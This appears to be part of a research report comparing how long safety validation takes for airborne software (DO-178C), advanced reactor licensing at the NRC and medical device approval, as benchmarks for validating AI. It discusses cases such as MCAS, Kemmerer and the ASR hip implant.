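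Writing the DO-178C standard took six years and eight months, from the committee's first meeting in March 2005 to November 2011, even though the committee kept most of the previous standard, DO-178B. It added supplements for newer techniques such as formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of a program. The authorities recognised DO-178C in 2013, and aircraft makers could keep using DO-178B in the meantime. Developers of a new kind of software with no accepted standard could wait years for one before they gathered any evidence about their own product.

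### Changing approved software

Developers can reuse much of the evidence from earlier approvals. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) sets out the European procedure, which closely matches the American one. The developer first reviews how the software has performed in earlier installations and resolves any safety problems, then checks that the level at which it was approved is high enough for the new use. Software approved at level C, for example, can't be used in a function whose failure would be catastrophic without further assurance work. If the level is high enough and the code stays the same, the original approval can stand.

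If the code changes, the developer carries out a change impact analysis to identify what the change could affect and which checks are needed to show that the software still works as intended. The developer does those checks and summarises the analysis for the regulator. A small change can therefore need much less work than a new program, though EASA gives no typical duration. The time depends on how much of the old evidence is still valid, which helps explain why the MAX was grounded for so long for a small repair.

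A change impact analysis works because engineers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that this kind of assurance depends on understanding how a program works in every circumstance, which is rarely feasible when a system has learned its behaviour from data.

### What the safety record supports

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has been due to a failure of verification, meaning code that did not meet its specification. The *Communications of the ACM* column adds that fly-by-wire systems had caused no deaths in more than 25 years of service. Software has also saved many lives. Rushby writes that half of all aviation deaths once happened when crews lost track of their position and flew sound aircraft into the ground. Warning systems that depend on software have largely ended these crashes.

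Flight software has failed. Rushby cites a 2008 incident in which an Airbus A330 pitched out of control west of Learmonth, Australia, seriously injuring people on board, and several other incidents without serious injuries. He concludes that essentially all flight software failures have come from faulty requirements and none from programming errors.

MCAS, the function behind the two MAX crashes, fits this pattern. Its requirements allowed it to rely on a single sensor, so testing the code against them more thoroughly would not have exposed the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby call the case typical but egregious. Holloway and Graydon had described the general weakness in January 2018, months before the first crash. They wrote that DO-178C takes the system's requirements from a separate process, so a developer who follows it may correctly implement bad requirements. That process also sets the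 software's level, so if engineers underestimate how severe a failure would be, as Boeing did with MCAS, the software may get fewer checks than it needs.

The record therefore supports the narrow claim that developers who follow the standard produce code that meets its requirements. The standard may not be the only cause. Rushby lists other likely ones: investigators study every accident and incident, aircraft designs change slowly, a few experienced companies do most of the work, and the complete aircraft is tested extensively. Nearly all airliner software goes through the same process, so there is no comparison group that would allow these effects to be separated.

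In 2011 Rushby worried that some of the other causes were weakening, as companies moved software work to contractors with no tradition of aviation safety. He also cited a trend for flight software to double in size every two years. If programmers make the same number of mistakes per thousand lines, ten years of such growth would produce 32 times as many mistakes. But in 2024 he and Bloomfield still reported no accidents from failed verification, which is decent evidence that the process had worked for more code than it was designed for.

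### Whether good process can justify a failure rate

Regulators state the safety target as a probability of failure, but DO-178C produces evidence of correctness. Critics object that nobody has shown how more evidence of correctness justifies claiming a lower probability of failure. Rushby, who thinks the standard works rather well, calls this a conundrum that has received "scant attention".

Holloway and Graydon found that in many places neither DO-178C nor its supporting documents explained why a set of objectives was sufficient. The committee behind the standard had tried to write a full rationale. Its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed much less about the reasons, and least of all about why an objective belonged to one level rather than another. EASA lets developers propose an alternative to DO-178C if it ensures equivalent safety, but it is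 hard to prove that a new method serves the purpose of an objective if nobody has stated that purpose.

Defenders of the standard can answer that it was never meant to produce a failure rate. Holloway and Graydon explain that if the requirements include everything necessary for safety, software that meets them is safe enough. This reasoning is valid, but it depends on the requirements being complete, and they were incomplete in the failures Rushby describes.

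Rushby offers a more ambitious reply, based on earlier work by Antonia Bertolino, Lorenzo Strigini and Bev Littlewood. He suggests asking how probable it is that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. He judges perfection against what the requirements should have been, so MCAS would not qualify. Reviews and tests can reasonably raise someone's confidence that a program is perfect, and a perfect program never fails. It follows that:

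P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

In the nuclear industry, regulators assume that protection software is imperfect, so they set the first factor to 1. Developers then run enough random tests to show that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If regulators accepted that careful development gives a 90% chance of perfection, the first factor would fall to 0.1, and developers could reach the same overall figure by testing to one failure in 100 demands, at much lower cost.

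Aviation authorities in effect do the reverse. They assume that imperfect software will fail, so the second factor is 1 and the development process has to justify the whole target. Taken literally, this means the process would have to make the odds a billion to one against any dangerous flaw. Rushby doesn't believe it does. Judging by known incidents, he thinks recent software may fail about once in ten million hours, or more often. He finds it plausible that testing the whole aircraft keeps the second factor below 10⁻³, which leaves 10⁻⁴ for the first. On these figures, one level A program in 10,000 would contain a dangerous flaw.

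The estimate is very rough. Rushby admits to cutting corners, and his formula gives failures per demand, while the aviation target is per hour. Most of the incidents were also not catastrophic, so his figure does not show that airliners miss the target of one in a billion. The formula does show that evidence about process can bear on reliability, but someone still has to judge the probability of perfection. The best check on that judgment is years of service, which regulators did not have when they approved the first fly-by-wire airliners.

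Rushby's idea also supports using a monitor, a small program that checks a safety rule while the main program runs. If the main program's output breaks the rule, the monitor signals other systems to ignore it. Suppose the main program has a one in 100,000 chance of failing, and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The chance of a failure that the monitor misses is then at most one in 100 million. Rushby argues that multiplying these two probabilities is valid, unlike multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary programs. It's also much easier to be confident that a short program is perfect than a long one. But engineers must still choose the right rule for the monitor to check, and a false alarm could switch off a function that the crew needs.

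## How long does reactor licensing take, and why did it become faster in 2026?

Nuclear engineers can calculate much of what a reactor will do from well-tested laws about heat, fluid flow and neutrons, whereas software engineers can't derive a program's failure rate from physics. Licensing a reactor is still slow, partly because the company has to show that the calculations are right for its particular plant. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether it has done so. In 2026 the NRC approved the construction of three advanced reactor plants, each less than two years after the application. All three still need operating licences, so much of the evidence will come later.

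### Two routes to an operating reactor

The older American licensing route, called Part 50 after its place in the federal regulations, has two steps. A company first applies for a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis. Once it has settled the details, it applies for an operating licence with a final analysis of the plant as built. It may not load fuel until the NRC grants that licence.

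A construction permit therefore doesn't authorise operation, and it doesn't necessarily approve the design either. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) states this for Kemmerer, a Wyoming plant designed by TerraPower. TerraPower hadn't asked the NRC to approve the safety of any design feature, so the staff made no findings on that.

The newer route, Part 52, moves more of the work to the start. A vendor asks the NRC to certify a standard design without naming a site. A power company can then apply for a combined licence to build and operate that design at one site. The NRC does not normally reopen questions it settled at certification. Before loading fuel, the company must still show that it built the plant to the approved criteria.

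The NRC took several years to certify the design of Westinghouse's AP1000, a large water-cooled reactor, and several years to certify NuScale's much smaller one. Neither certificate led quickly to a working plant in the US. The two AP1000s in Georgia started up years late, and NuScale and its first customers cancelled their project before building it.

Many plants can use one certified reactor design, just as a manufacturer can build many aircraft from one type design. But FAA pilots fly a new airliner before the agency certifies it, whereas the NRC can certify a reactor that nobody has built, so it has to rely on analysis and partial experiments.

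Britain also assesses reactor designs before anyone applies to build at a site, in a process called generic design assessment. The regulators gave the AP1000 an interim acceptance that left a list of issues open. Westinghouse paused the work until it had a prospective British customer, and closed the issues years later. The time from the start of the assessment to the final acceptance therefore overstates the review time, because it includes this commercial pause. The final acceptance didn't authorise construction, and nobody has built an AP1000 in Britain.

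### What the safety analysis contains

The Kemmerer reactor will use liquid sodium to cool its core. Sodium boils at such a high temperature that the reactor can run near atmospheric pressure, so little pressure would push radioactive material out through a leak. But sodium burns in air and reacts with water and concrete, and sodium fires are hard to fight.

Engineers analyse design-basis accidents, which the plant must withstand without exceeding limits on radiation doses outside, and they have to choose how severe each accident is. In Kemmerer's preliminary analysis, for example, no more than one control rod moves out of the core by mistake, and pumps that lose power slow down gradually instead of seizing.

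Worse cases are possible, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application*. The committee, a panel of experts that reviews applications independently of the NRC's staff, notes that an interlock prevents several rods from moving out at once, but that TerraPower hasn't classed it as safety equipment. The company plans to reconsider the classification before it applies to operate. Boeing made a similar judgment when it classified the failure of MCAS as less than catastrophic.

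Engineers use computer models to predict temperatures, pressures and radiation doses in each accident. They validate these models by comparing the predictions with experiments, because they can't melt a full-sized core as a test. AI may have no equivalent to this method. Kemmerer's emergency cooling relies partly on natural circulation, in which hot sodium and air rise and cooler sodium and air replace them without a pump. The committee expects TerraPower to validate its models of this flow before the plant gets an operating licence. The company must also show that it can keep the long air passages clear, because a blockage could stop the air flow even if the models are correct.

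Some of the calculations are unusually hard. In a fast reactor like this one, a change in the core's shape can raise its power, so engineers must calculate how the fuel rods bend as they heat up. The committee found that the preliminary report did not discuss the uncertainties in these calculations or how much margin they left.

Probabilistic risk assessment adds an estimate of how often each accident would happen. Analysts take the frequency of an event that could start an accident and multiply it by the probability that each safeguard then fails. In an invented example, a reactor's pumps lose power once in ten years, the main shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands and the backup fails once in 100. The frequency of all three together is:

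0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per year, or once in ten million years

That calculation assumes the two shutdown systems fail independently. If a shared fault makes the backup fail one time in ten when the main system has failed, the frequency rises to 10⁻⁶ per year, or once in a million years.

Kemmerer's application is the first for a US power reactor to base its safety case mainly on a risk assessment. TerraPower followed the Licensing Modernization Project, a method the NRC's staff endorsed in 2020. Analysts use the risk assessment to choose which accidents to study, decide which equipment needs the strictest treatment, and check that enough layers of protection remain when one fails. They then compare each accident's radiation dose with a curve that allows larger doses for rarer events.

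The method sets no dose limit for accidents rarer than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or once in two million years, but analysts must still check that the harm wouldn't rise suddenly just below that frequency. In the invented example, the first estimate falls below the cutoff and the second above it, so whether a dose limit applies depends on a single judgment about shared faults. TerraPower has promised to examine every scenario with a frequency of at least 10⁻⁷ per year, and any rarer scenario with a very high dose.

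Designers of earlier sodium reactors also considered an accident in which the safeguards all fail and the fuel moves into a more reactive arrangement, possibly forcing sodium out of the vessel. TerraPower intends to show that such an accident is too improbable to be credible, and it won't design specifically for the consequences. That shortens the analysis, but the plant's safety depends more heavily on the probability estimate. The committee plans to examine the argument when TerraPower applies for an operating license.

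### The three permits of 2026

Kemmerer was the first of the three plants to be approved. The government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) wants to build a BWRX-300, a small water-cooled reactor, at Clinch River in Tennessee. The Long Mott plant in Texas would have four helium-cooled reactors, designed by X-energy, to supply heat and electricity to a Dow chemical plant.

| Plant | Pre-application work | Filing to approval | Construction and start-up |
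|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer | several years | March 2024 to March 2026: 23 months | construction due to end February 2031, full power late 2031 |
| Clinch River | February 2022 to April 2025: 3 years 2 months | May 2025 to September 2026: 16 months | no construction date |
| Long Mott | from 2018: about 7 years | March 2025 to November 2026: 19 months | no decision to build, start-up hoped for in the early 2030s |

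The official review times are shorter because the NRC starts counting when it accepts an application, and it doesn't always stop at the same point. For Kemmerer, the NRC (2026) announced a technical review of less than 18 months. The Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor* dates the acceptance to 14 May 2024 and the final safety evaluation to 1 December 2025, about 18 and a half months later. The commissioners needed another three months for a hearing required by law, so the whole review lasted almost 22 months.

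Clinch River's 14 months include the hearing. NRC staff finished their safety evaluation in June 2026, about 11 months after accepting the application. The NRC said it finished four months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). But the NRC had forecast 17 months when it accepted the application, according to World Nuclear News' *Clinch River application accepted for review*, so 14 months would be only three months ahead.

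Even 14 months is longer than twelve months, the longest lead in the AI2040 roadmap's range, and it excludes the applicant's work before filing. The NRC's *Clinch River Nuclear Site Application* lists more than three years of pre-application work, nearly three times the length of the review. Before TVA applied to build this reactor, an early permit issued in 2019 had also established that the site was suitable for a nuclear plant. X-energy and Dow had been working with the NRC on the Texas design since 2018, according to the Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project*.

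Construction will take longer than any of the reviews. TerraPower started non-nuclear work at Kemmerer in June 2024 and expects to finish building in February 2031, almost five years after the permit. Wyoming DEQ's *Courtesy Public Notice of Approved Amendment to the WDEQ Industrial Siting Permit* lists full power for the last quarter of 2031. That would be more than seven and a half years after the application.

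The other two plants now face bigger obstacles than NRC review. TVA is still negotiating with partners over who will bear the costs. Dow must complete more engineering work and get its board's approval, and it expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, according to Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*. A faster review may therefore not bring either plant into operation sooner.

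### What shortened the reviews

Licensing became faster partly because applicants did more work before filing. TerraPower had sent the NRC white papers and technical reports for years, and in October 2023 it asked the staff to check a draft of its application. The NRC's *Preapplication Readiness Assessment Report for Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1* (2024) is dated 19 March 2024, nine days before TerraPower filed. The final application was 14,000 pages long, according to POWER's *A Historic First*. TVA also had the staff check drafts of its safety and environmental reports, and its reactor builds on an older design that had already gone through licensing.

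Early talks can save time overall if they keep a company from spending a year on an analysis that the regulator won't accept. They can also move the same work to before the official review starts, where it isn't counted as review time. We can't tell from the published dates how much of each happened.

TerraPower also gave the NRC less to review. It put the turbines and the molten-salt tanks, which store heat from the reactor, in a separate part of the site, and argued that their failure wouldn't endanger the reactor. Its chief executive told POWER that roughly two-thirds of the plant then fell under Wyoming's oversight instead of the NRC's. A legal commentary on Mondaq attributes the faster review to this separation, the early engagement, and an application that needed no revision after filing.

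The NRC changed its own methods too. Its staff credit a core team of reviewers, extensive audits and shorter documents for the faster Kemmerer review. They also examined 13 of TerraPower's technical reports in parallel with the application instead of finishing them first. Experience with similar designs also helps. The NRC used 60% fewer staff resources to review Hermes 2, a pair of test reactors, than on the first Hermes reactor.

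Congress passed laws in 2019 and 2024 to make licensing more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to finish reviews of new reactors within 18 months. The NRC has since proposed faster hearings. It has also proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing rules (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

The Kemmerer review gives some indication of how much the deadlines mattered. The NRC first set a 27-month schedule in June 2024, when it already had the full application and knew how much preparation TerraPower had done. TerraPower's *NRC Approves the Natrium® Reactor Construction Permit* dates the streamlining to 2025, after that schedule was set. The staff finished about eight or nine months early. Early engagement and a complete application can explain why the first estimate wasn't longer, but they can't easily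 explain the early finish, because the NRC knew about both when it made the estimate. New working methods, prompt answers from TerraPower and political pressure are more likely explanations, though the first estimate may simply have been cautious.

Environmental reviews have shortened even more. A full environmental impact statement took three to six years in earlier commercial cases, according to POWER's *NRC Clears Long Mott’s Environmental Review on a Faster Path*, and 18 months for Kemmerer. For Long Mott, the NRC tried a narrower assessment first. It finished in under a year and found no significant impact, so it didn't have to prepare a full statement. This speedup has little bearing on AI validation, because an environmental review doesn't test whether a reactor's safety systems work.

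### Whether the faster reviews are weaker

Before the NRC issued any of these permits, Victor Gilinsky, a former commissioner, argued that the 2024 law would weaken the agency's safety reviews and inspections in the name of efficiency (Gilinsky, 2024). Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, has since made more specific criticisms.

In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Rushed Approval of Bill Gates’ Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* (2025), Lyman's main complaint is that the NRC staff met their deadline for Kemmerer by postponing hard questions. The most important is about containment. Conventional plants have a strong building around the reactor to hold in radioactive material if the core melts. TerraPower instead proposes a "functional containment", a series of barriers around the fuel and coolant meant to do the same job together. Lyman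 quotes the staff as saying they had not reached a final determination on whether it would be adequate. He argues that if they later decide it isn't, adding a containment building to a partly built plant would be utterly impractical.

Lyman (2026), in *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors is Another Clear Sign*, repeats the objection for Long Mott. That design's safety relies almost entirely on fuel that is meant to hold its radioactive material even in a severe accident, and he says nobody has demonstrated that it would.

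The NRC denies trading safety for speed. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, called the Kemmerer decision timely and "grounded in a rigorous and independent safety review". When the staff finished their evaluation, the official in charge thanked TerraPower for answering questions promptly, according to Cowboy State Daily's *TerraPower’s Kemmerer Nuclear Plant Clears Key Regulatory Hurdle A Month Early* (2025). Both statements come from the agency under criticism, and neither addresses Lyman's point about postponed questions.

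A construction permit has always allowed a company to start building with a preliminary design, and the NRC can still refuse the operating licence. One of the least mature parts of TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor is the heat exchanger between the sodium and the molten salt, which could react with each other if it leaked. The NRC staff proposed a permit condition requiring annual reports on research into the heat exchanger, so that they can spot problems before TerraPower applies for an operating licence. The NRC's advisory committee also supported the permit after examining the reactor's containment. It acknowledged that the barriers may leak more than those of earlier sodium reactors, but expected the other safety features to reduce the overall risk, and thought it reasonable to expect that TerraPower could fully justify the approach later.

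Lyman and the committee largely agree about what remains unresolved. The committee's list includes containment, passive cooling, sodium fires, earthquakes, uncertainties and safety margins. They disagree about whether these issues can safely wait until after construction. The committee's support is good evidence that nothing known so far rules the design out. But Lyman is right that the NRC will find it harder to demand a major change once a company has spent most of the money on a plant he prices at $10 billion. None of the three plants has run, so there is no operating record to show whether the faster reviews missed anything.

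The questions the NRC postponed matter more than the speed of its first decision for estimating how long it takes to produce evidence. NRC staff took 18 months to judge whether TerraPower's preliminary design was good enough to build. TerraPower will spend some of the following years validating models, finishing experiments and measuring margins, and the NRC must then review that evidence before the plant can run.

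### Hanford's B Reactor

Engineers can build a reactor much faster when no outside body has to approve it. During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont designed and built the B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, for the US government, to make plutonium for atomic bombs. The project went from design to operation in less than the four years the US spent at war, whereas Kemmerer's construction alone will take longer than that.

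Soon after the B Reactor first reached substantial power, its output fell until it shut down on its own. Some hours later it could run again, but then its power fell in the same way. Physicists traced the cause to xenon-135. When uranium splits, it produces iodine-135, which turns into xenon-135 over the following hours. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons extremely well, so fewer are left to split more uranium, and the power drops. With the reactor off, half of the xenon decays in about nine hours, and eventually the chain reaction can restart. Earlier reactors had run at such low power that too little xenon built up for anyone to notice.

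DuPont's engineers had given the reactor more fuel channels than the physicists' calculations required, in case of unforeseen problems. Operators loaded fuel into the spare channels, and the larger core produced enough neutrons to keep the reactor running despite the xenon. Without those channels, the engineers would probably have had to rebuild the reactor or accept much lower power.

The spare channels made up for an effect nobody had known about, because the xenon left the reactor short of neutrons and extra fuel could supply them. If the unknown effect had raised the power instead, more fuel would have made it worse. The first failure was also harmless, so the physicists could watch it happen, work out the cause and try again. The spare channels could not have revealed the xenon in advance, and they would have been no use if the first failure had destroyed the core.

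The story is also well known partly because it ended well, so it is weak evidence of how often hurried engineering turns out safely. A containment building provides a different kind of margin, because it can hold in some of the radioactive material even when an accident starts in a way nobody predicted. Kemmerer's functional containment depends more on TerraPower having predicted the right accidents.

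## How long does approval of a medical device take, and what does it rest on?

Companies test many of the riskiest medical devices on people before selling them, and those trials can take years. They run trials because nobody can calculate from the drawings of an artificial hip how a patient's tissue will react to it after ten years, the way engineers can calculate how hot a reactor core will get after a pump fails. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a device may go on sale, usually within a year of receiving the trial results.

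### Three routes to the US market

Most new devices reach the market because they resemble an older one. Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The maker of a new infusion pump, for example, might compare its flow rates and alarms with those of an older pump. Laboratory tests are often enough, and most of these devices need no clinical trial. Because the company has to show similarity, the evidence for the new device is only as good as what doctors know about the predicate.

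The De Novo route is for devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate. The company must show that a set of controls gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Some controls, such as labelling rules, apply to every device, and the FDA can add special ones, such as a particular test. Once the FDA grants the request, the device can serve as a predicate for later devices.

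Premarket approval (PMA) is for the highest-risk class of devices, which includes replacement heart valves and implanted defibrillators. The company must show that this particular device is safe and effective, normally with data from patients. The FDA can ask a panel of outside experts for advice, which lengthens the review.

The FDA receives far more submissions claiming that a device is similar to an existing one than submissions for novel devices. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it received 4,151 510(k) submissions, 69 De Novo requests and 90 applications in the category that covers new PMAs, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. It also received 491 requests to change devices that already had a PMA. Like the maker of a derivative aircraft, a company changing an approved device can reuse much of its old evidence, and makers of AI-enabled devices can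 get some changes approved in advance.

### What the FDA's averages measure

The FDA sets its targets in "FDA days", the days when it is reviewing a submission. The count starts once the FDA has a submission complete enough to review. If the FDA finds a serious gap, it sends the company a letter and stops counting until the company answers. The total time to a decision includes the time the company spends answering, so it is closer to how long the company waits.

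The averages below come from the FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026), which covers decisions up to 30 June 2026. They are for submissions from fiscal year 2025, except in the last row, which covers only two decisions from 2024.

| Route | Target in FDA days | Average FDA days | Average company days | Average total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 90 | 76 | 66 | 141 |
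| De Novo | 150 | 132 | 146 | 278 |
| PMA without a panel | 180 | 173 | 67 | 240 |
| PMA with a panel | 320 | 284 | 218 | 502 |

The averages for De Novo and PMA will probably rise, because the FDA had yet to decide 12 of the 62 De Novo requests and 13 of the 86 PMAs without a panel, and the slowest cases finish last. The previous year's PMA average of 320 days, or ten and a half months, is better for planning because 63 of those 64 applications had been decided.

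The FDA tends to finish just before its deadline. Among the 2025 PMAs, the FDA time was 178 days at the 40th percentile and 180 at both the 60th and the 80th. The applications surely differ in difficulty by more than two days' work, so the deadline seems to determine much of the review time. An AI developer can learn from these figures how long the FDA has agreed to take, but not how long it takes to review evidence properly. The negotiated targets would change little under a draft agreement for 2028 to 2032, which MedTech Dive reports would keep the goal for total PMA time at 285 days and reduce the 510(k) goal from 128 days to 112.

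The FDA's count of PMA decisions also includes letters telling a company that its application is not approvable, which made up eight of the 63 decisions in the 2024 group. Analysts at the investment bank BTIG counted only approvals and found that devices approved in the first half of 2026 had taken almost 599 days on average, up from about 402 the year before (MedTech Dive (2026)). The FDA approved only 23 devices in those six months, and a few very slow ones raised the average. Still, BTIG's figure is more useful than the FDA's 240 days to a company that wants to know when it can start selling.

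In 2024 the FDA cleared 83% of the 510(k) submissions it accepted, but it granted only 29 of 72 De Novo requests (40%), which are for novel devices. It declined 18, and the other 25 lapsed or their makers withdrew them. The first AI system that anyone wants to trust with a large, irreversible action would also have no predicate to be compared with, so the De Novo record is more relevant to it than the 510(k) record, even though De Novo devices are not especially dangerous.

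### How long European certification takes

In the European Union, notified bodies certify most devices that carry more than minimal risk. National authorities appoint these organisations, and manufacturers pay them. Notified bodies check the manufacturer's quality system, which covers how it designs and makes its products. For riskier devices, they also examine the file on the product itself.

European certification generally takes longer than an FDA review. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from an association of notified bodies, gives these times to a new certificate under the EU's Medical Device Regulation:

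| Time to a new certificate | Share |
|---|---|
| under 6 months | 14% |
| 6–12 months | 17% |
| 13–18 months | 48% |
| 19–24 months | 15% |
| over 24 months | 7% |

About 70% took more than a year. A separate European Commission survey found similar times. To certify both the quality system and the product, 60% of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months after the contract was signed and 29% took 19 to 24 months, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. Getting to a signed contract usually added up to two months.

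The Commission's survey also attributes 58% of the time to the manufacturer and 42% to the notified body. If that split holds for a certificate that takes 13 to 18 months, the notified body takes about five and a half to seven and a half months. The FDA's share of a PMA without a panel is just under six months. Notified bodies and the FDA therefore seem to spend similar amounts of time on risky devices, and much of the gap in the totals comes from the time European manufacturers take to supply what is missing. The comparison is rough because the European figures mix devices of different risk and include audits of the quality system.

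*Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* reports that notified bodies had received 28,489 applications under the regulation by February 2025 and issued 12,177 certificates. They had rejected only 650 applications, most often because they were incomplete. The backlog was still large at the end of that year, when Team-NB's members had received 25,978 applications and issued 13,953 certificates (*Survey Results from Team Notified Body on the MDR and IVDR*). Many of these devices had been on sale for years and needed new certificates because the law had changed, so the backlog is due to the new rules as well as the difficulty of the evidence.

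### The whole path of a high-risk implant

These figures all start after the company has finished most of the work. The hypothetical heart pump from the start of this report took 96 months, of which the regulator needed nine. Dividing the other 87 months into steps shows which steps more money or a faster regulator could shorten.

| Step | Months | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Design and engineering | 0–24 | 24 months |
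| Bench and animal tests | 24–42 | 18 months |
| Pilot study | 42–51 | 9 months |
| Pivotal trial: enrolling patients | 51–69 | 18 months |
| Pivotal trial: following the last patients | 69–81 | 12 months |
| Analysis of the results | 81–84 | 3 months |
| Assembling the application | 84–87 | 3 months |
| Review | 87–96 | 9 months |

Engineers run the pump in a tank of fluid for months to see what wears out. Animal tests then show whether it damages blood or causes clots. Before the company can study a risky device in people, it needs the FDA's permission, called an investigational device exemption.

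The pilot study might involve ten patients. That's too few to establish that the pump helps, but the study can reveal an obvious danger or a flaw in the surgical technique while few people are at risk. The pivotal trial is the large one that the company will rely on in its application. It ends only when the last patient to join has lived with the pump for the agreed time, or has died.

Companies can ask the FDA whether a planned trial would be acceptable, much as aircraft makers agree with the FAA on their means of compliance. The FDA received 4,502 requests for such early feedback on devices in 2025 and aims to reply within 70 days. The reply could save a company from running a three-year trial that measures the wrong thing.

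If the FDA halved its review time, the pump would reach patients four and a half months sooner, a saving of less than 5%. Signing up twice as many hospitals might halve the enrolment period and save nine months. But more money would not shorten the twelve months of follow-up, because the company has promised to show what happens to patients after a year. The engineers with the worn engine seal faced the same limit, since they could not replace running time with more engines.

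Real programmes follow the same order and can run even longer. Doctors in France implanted the first artificial aortic valve that could be threaded through a blood vessel, without opening the chest, many years before the FDA approved one. In between, engineers redesigned the valve and the tube that delivers it, doctors tried several ways of reaching the heart, and a large American trial enrolled and followed its patients. European patients could get the valve years earlier than Americans because European rules did not require such a trial first. The time to general use therefore depends on how much evidence a regulator requires as well as on the device itself.

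### Trials in place of a predictive model

Doctors had a good theory of why a new aortic valve should help, since a narrowed valve reduces blood flow to the body and a wider one should restore it. But they could not calculate whether the benefit would outweigh the strokes, bleeding and leaks that the procedure might cause in frail patients. Researchers found out through a trial, which did not require a model of the body. They randomly assigned patients to the new valve or the usual care and compared how many in each group died. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought of, so a large difference in deaths probably comes from the treatment.

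Medical devices are relevant to AI validation because nobody can yet calculate what a large AI system will do from its internal workings, and medicine has long experience of approving things with similarly limited understanding.

Plausible theories do fail in trials. Several companies developed catheters that destroy nerves around the arteries of the kidney, which should lower blood pressure. Early studies reported large drops. Then a bigger American trial gave some patients a sham procedure, without letting them know whether they'd had the real one, and their blood pressure fell almost as much as the treated group's. The early studies had credited the device with an effect that came largely from something else. The theory was not simply wrong, though, since companies improved the technique and the FDA has since approved newer versions.

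A trial can replace a model only if researchers define the population, because the result applies to people like those in the trial. The valve trial enrolled patients who were too ill for open-heart surgery, so companies had to run further trials to find out whether healthier patients should have the valve.

Researchers also need an outcome they can measure within the trial, and enough patients to distinguish the device's effect from luck. Suppose 30% of patients die within a year under the usual care and 20% die with a new pump. With 300 patients in each group, that's 90 deaths against 60. Chance typically moves the difference between groups of this size by about 3.5 percentage points, so a ten-point gap is hard to attribute to luck. With 30 patients in each group, it would be nine deaths against six, and the typical movement from chance would be about 11 points, so the trial would reveal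 very little about whether the pump works better.

Somebody must also notice the failures before they harm many people. If the pump clots in the third patient of a ten-patient pilot study, the doctors can stop before the other seven receive it. Each failure is a tragedy for one family, but researchers can learn from it without anyone else being hurt. An action that affects a whole country at once can't be stopped after harming only a few people.

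### A hip implant cleared by likeness

Companies sometimes skip the clinical trial because their device resembles an older one. DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, sold an artificial hip called the ASR, in which a metal ball turned inside a metal cup. Surgeons hoped the metal would outlast the usual plastic lining and the larger ball would slip out of its socket less often. The FDA cleared the version for total hip replacement through the 510(k) route, without a clinical trial.

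The claim of likeness was plausible because surgeons had used metal-on-metal hips for decades and other large metal balls were already on sale. But the ASR had a shallower cup than many of its rivals. Laboratory machines generally tested hips with the cup at a favourable angle, which surgeons cannot always achieve in a patient. When the cup sat too steeply, the ball rubbed against its rim and shed tiny particles of cobalt and chromium. In some patients the particles destroyed muscle and bone around the joint, and surgeons had to operate again to remove the implant.

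The warning came mostly from national registries in Australia and Britain, which record every joint replacement and repeat operation. They showed that patients with the ASR needed repeat surgery unusually often. DePuy eventually recalled it worldwide, after surgeons had implanted it in tens of thousands of people.

An invented example shows why so many people can receive a bad implant before anyone notices. Suppose 1% of patients with an ordinary hip implant need a repeat operation each year. A faulty implant performs just as well for two years, but after that 4% of its patients need a repeat operation each year. Surgeons fit 10,000 of these faulty implants a year.

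| Years since the operation | Repeat operations per 1,000 ordinary hips | Repeat operations per 1,000 faulty hips | People with the faulty hip by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 140 | 50,000 |

A two-year trial would have missed the fault in this hip implant, however many patients it enrolled. Five years would have been long enough to find it, but requiring trials of that length would also keep good implants off the market for five years. Approval based on similarity to an older device is supposed to avoid that choice by relying on the older device's years of use. This fails when the new device differs in the feature that determines how it wears.

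The FDA put off requiring evidence of how the ASR hip performed in patients over several years, and nobody had arranged to collect that evidence before large numbers of people had the implant. The FDA later ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study their patients, and then required premarket approval for total hip implants of this kind.

One recall doesn't prove that clearance by likeness is generally unsafe. The FDA clears thousands of devices this way every year, and many are simple products whose failures do little harm. The route remains fast for orthopaedic devices, which took 109 days on average in 2025, against 141 for all 510(k)s. The FDA decided on 546 orthopaedic devices and found 539 equivalent to their predicates. Clearance by likeness seems reasonable for a new screw with the same shape and alloy as an old one. But the ASR shows that the safety of this method depends heavily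 on whether somebody has identified the differences that matter.

### Ventilators in an emergency

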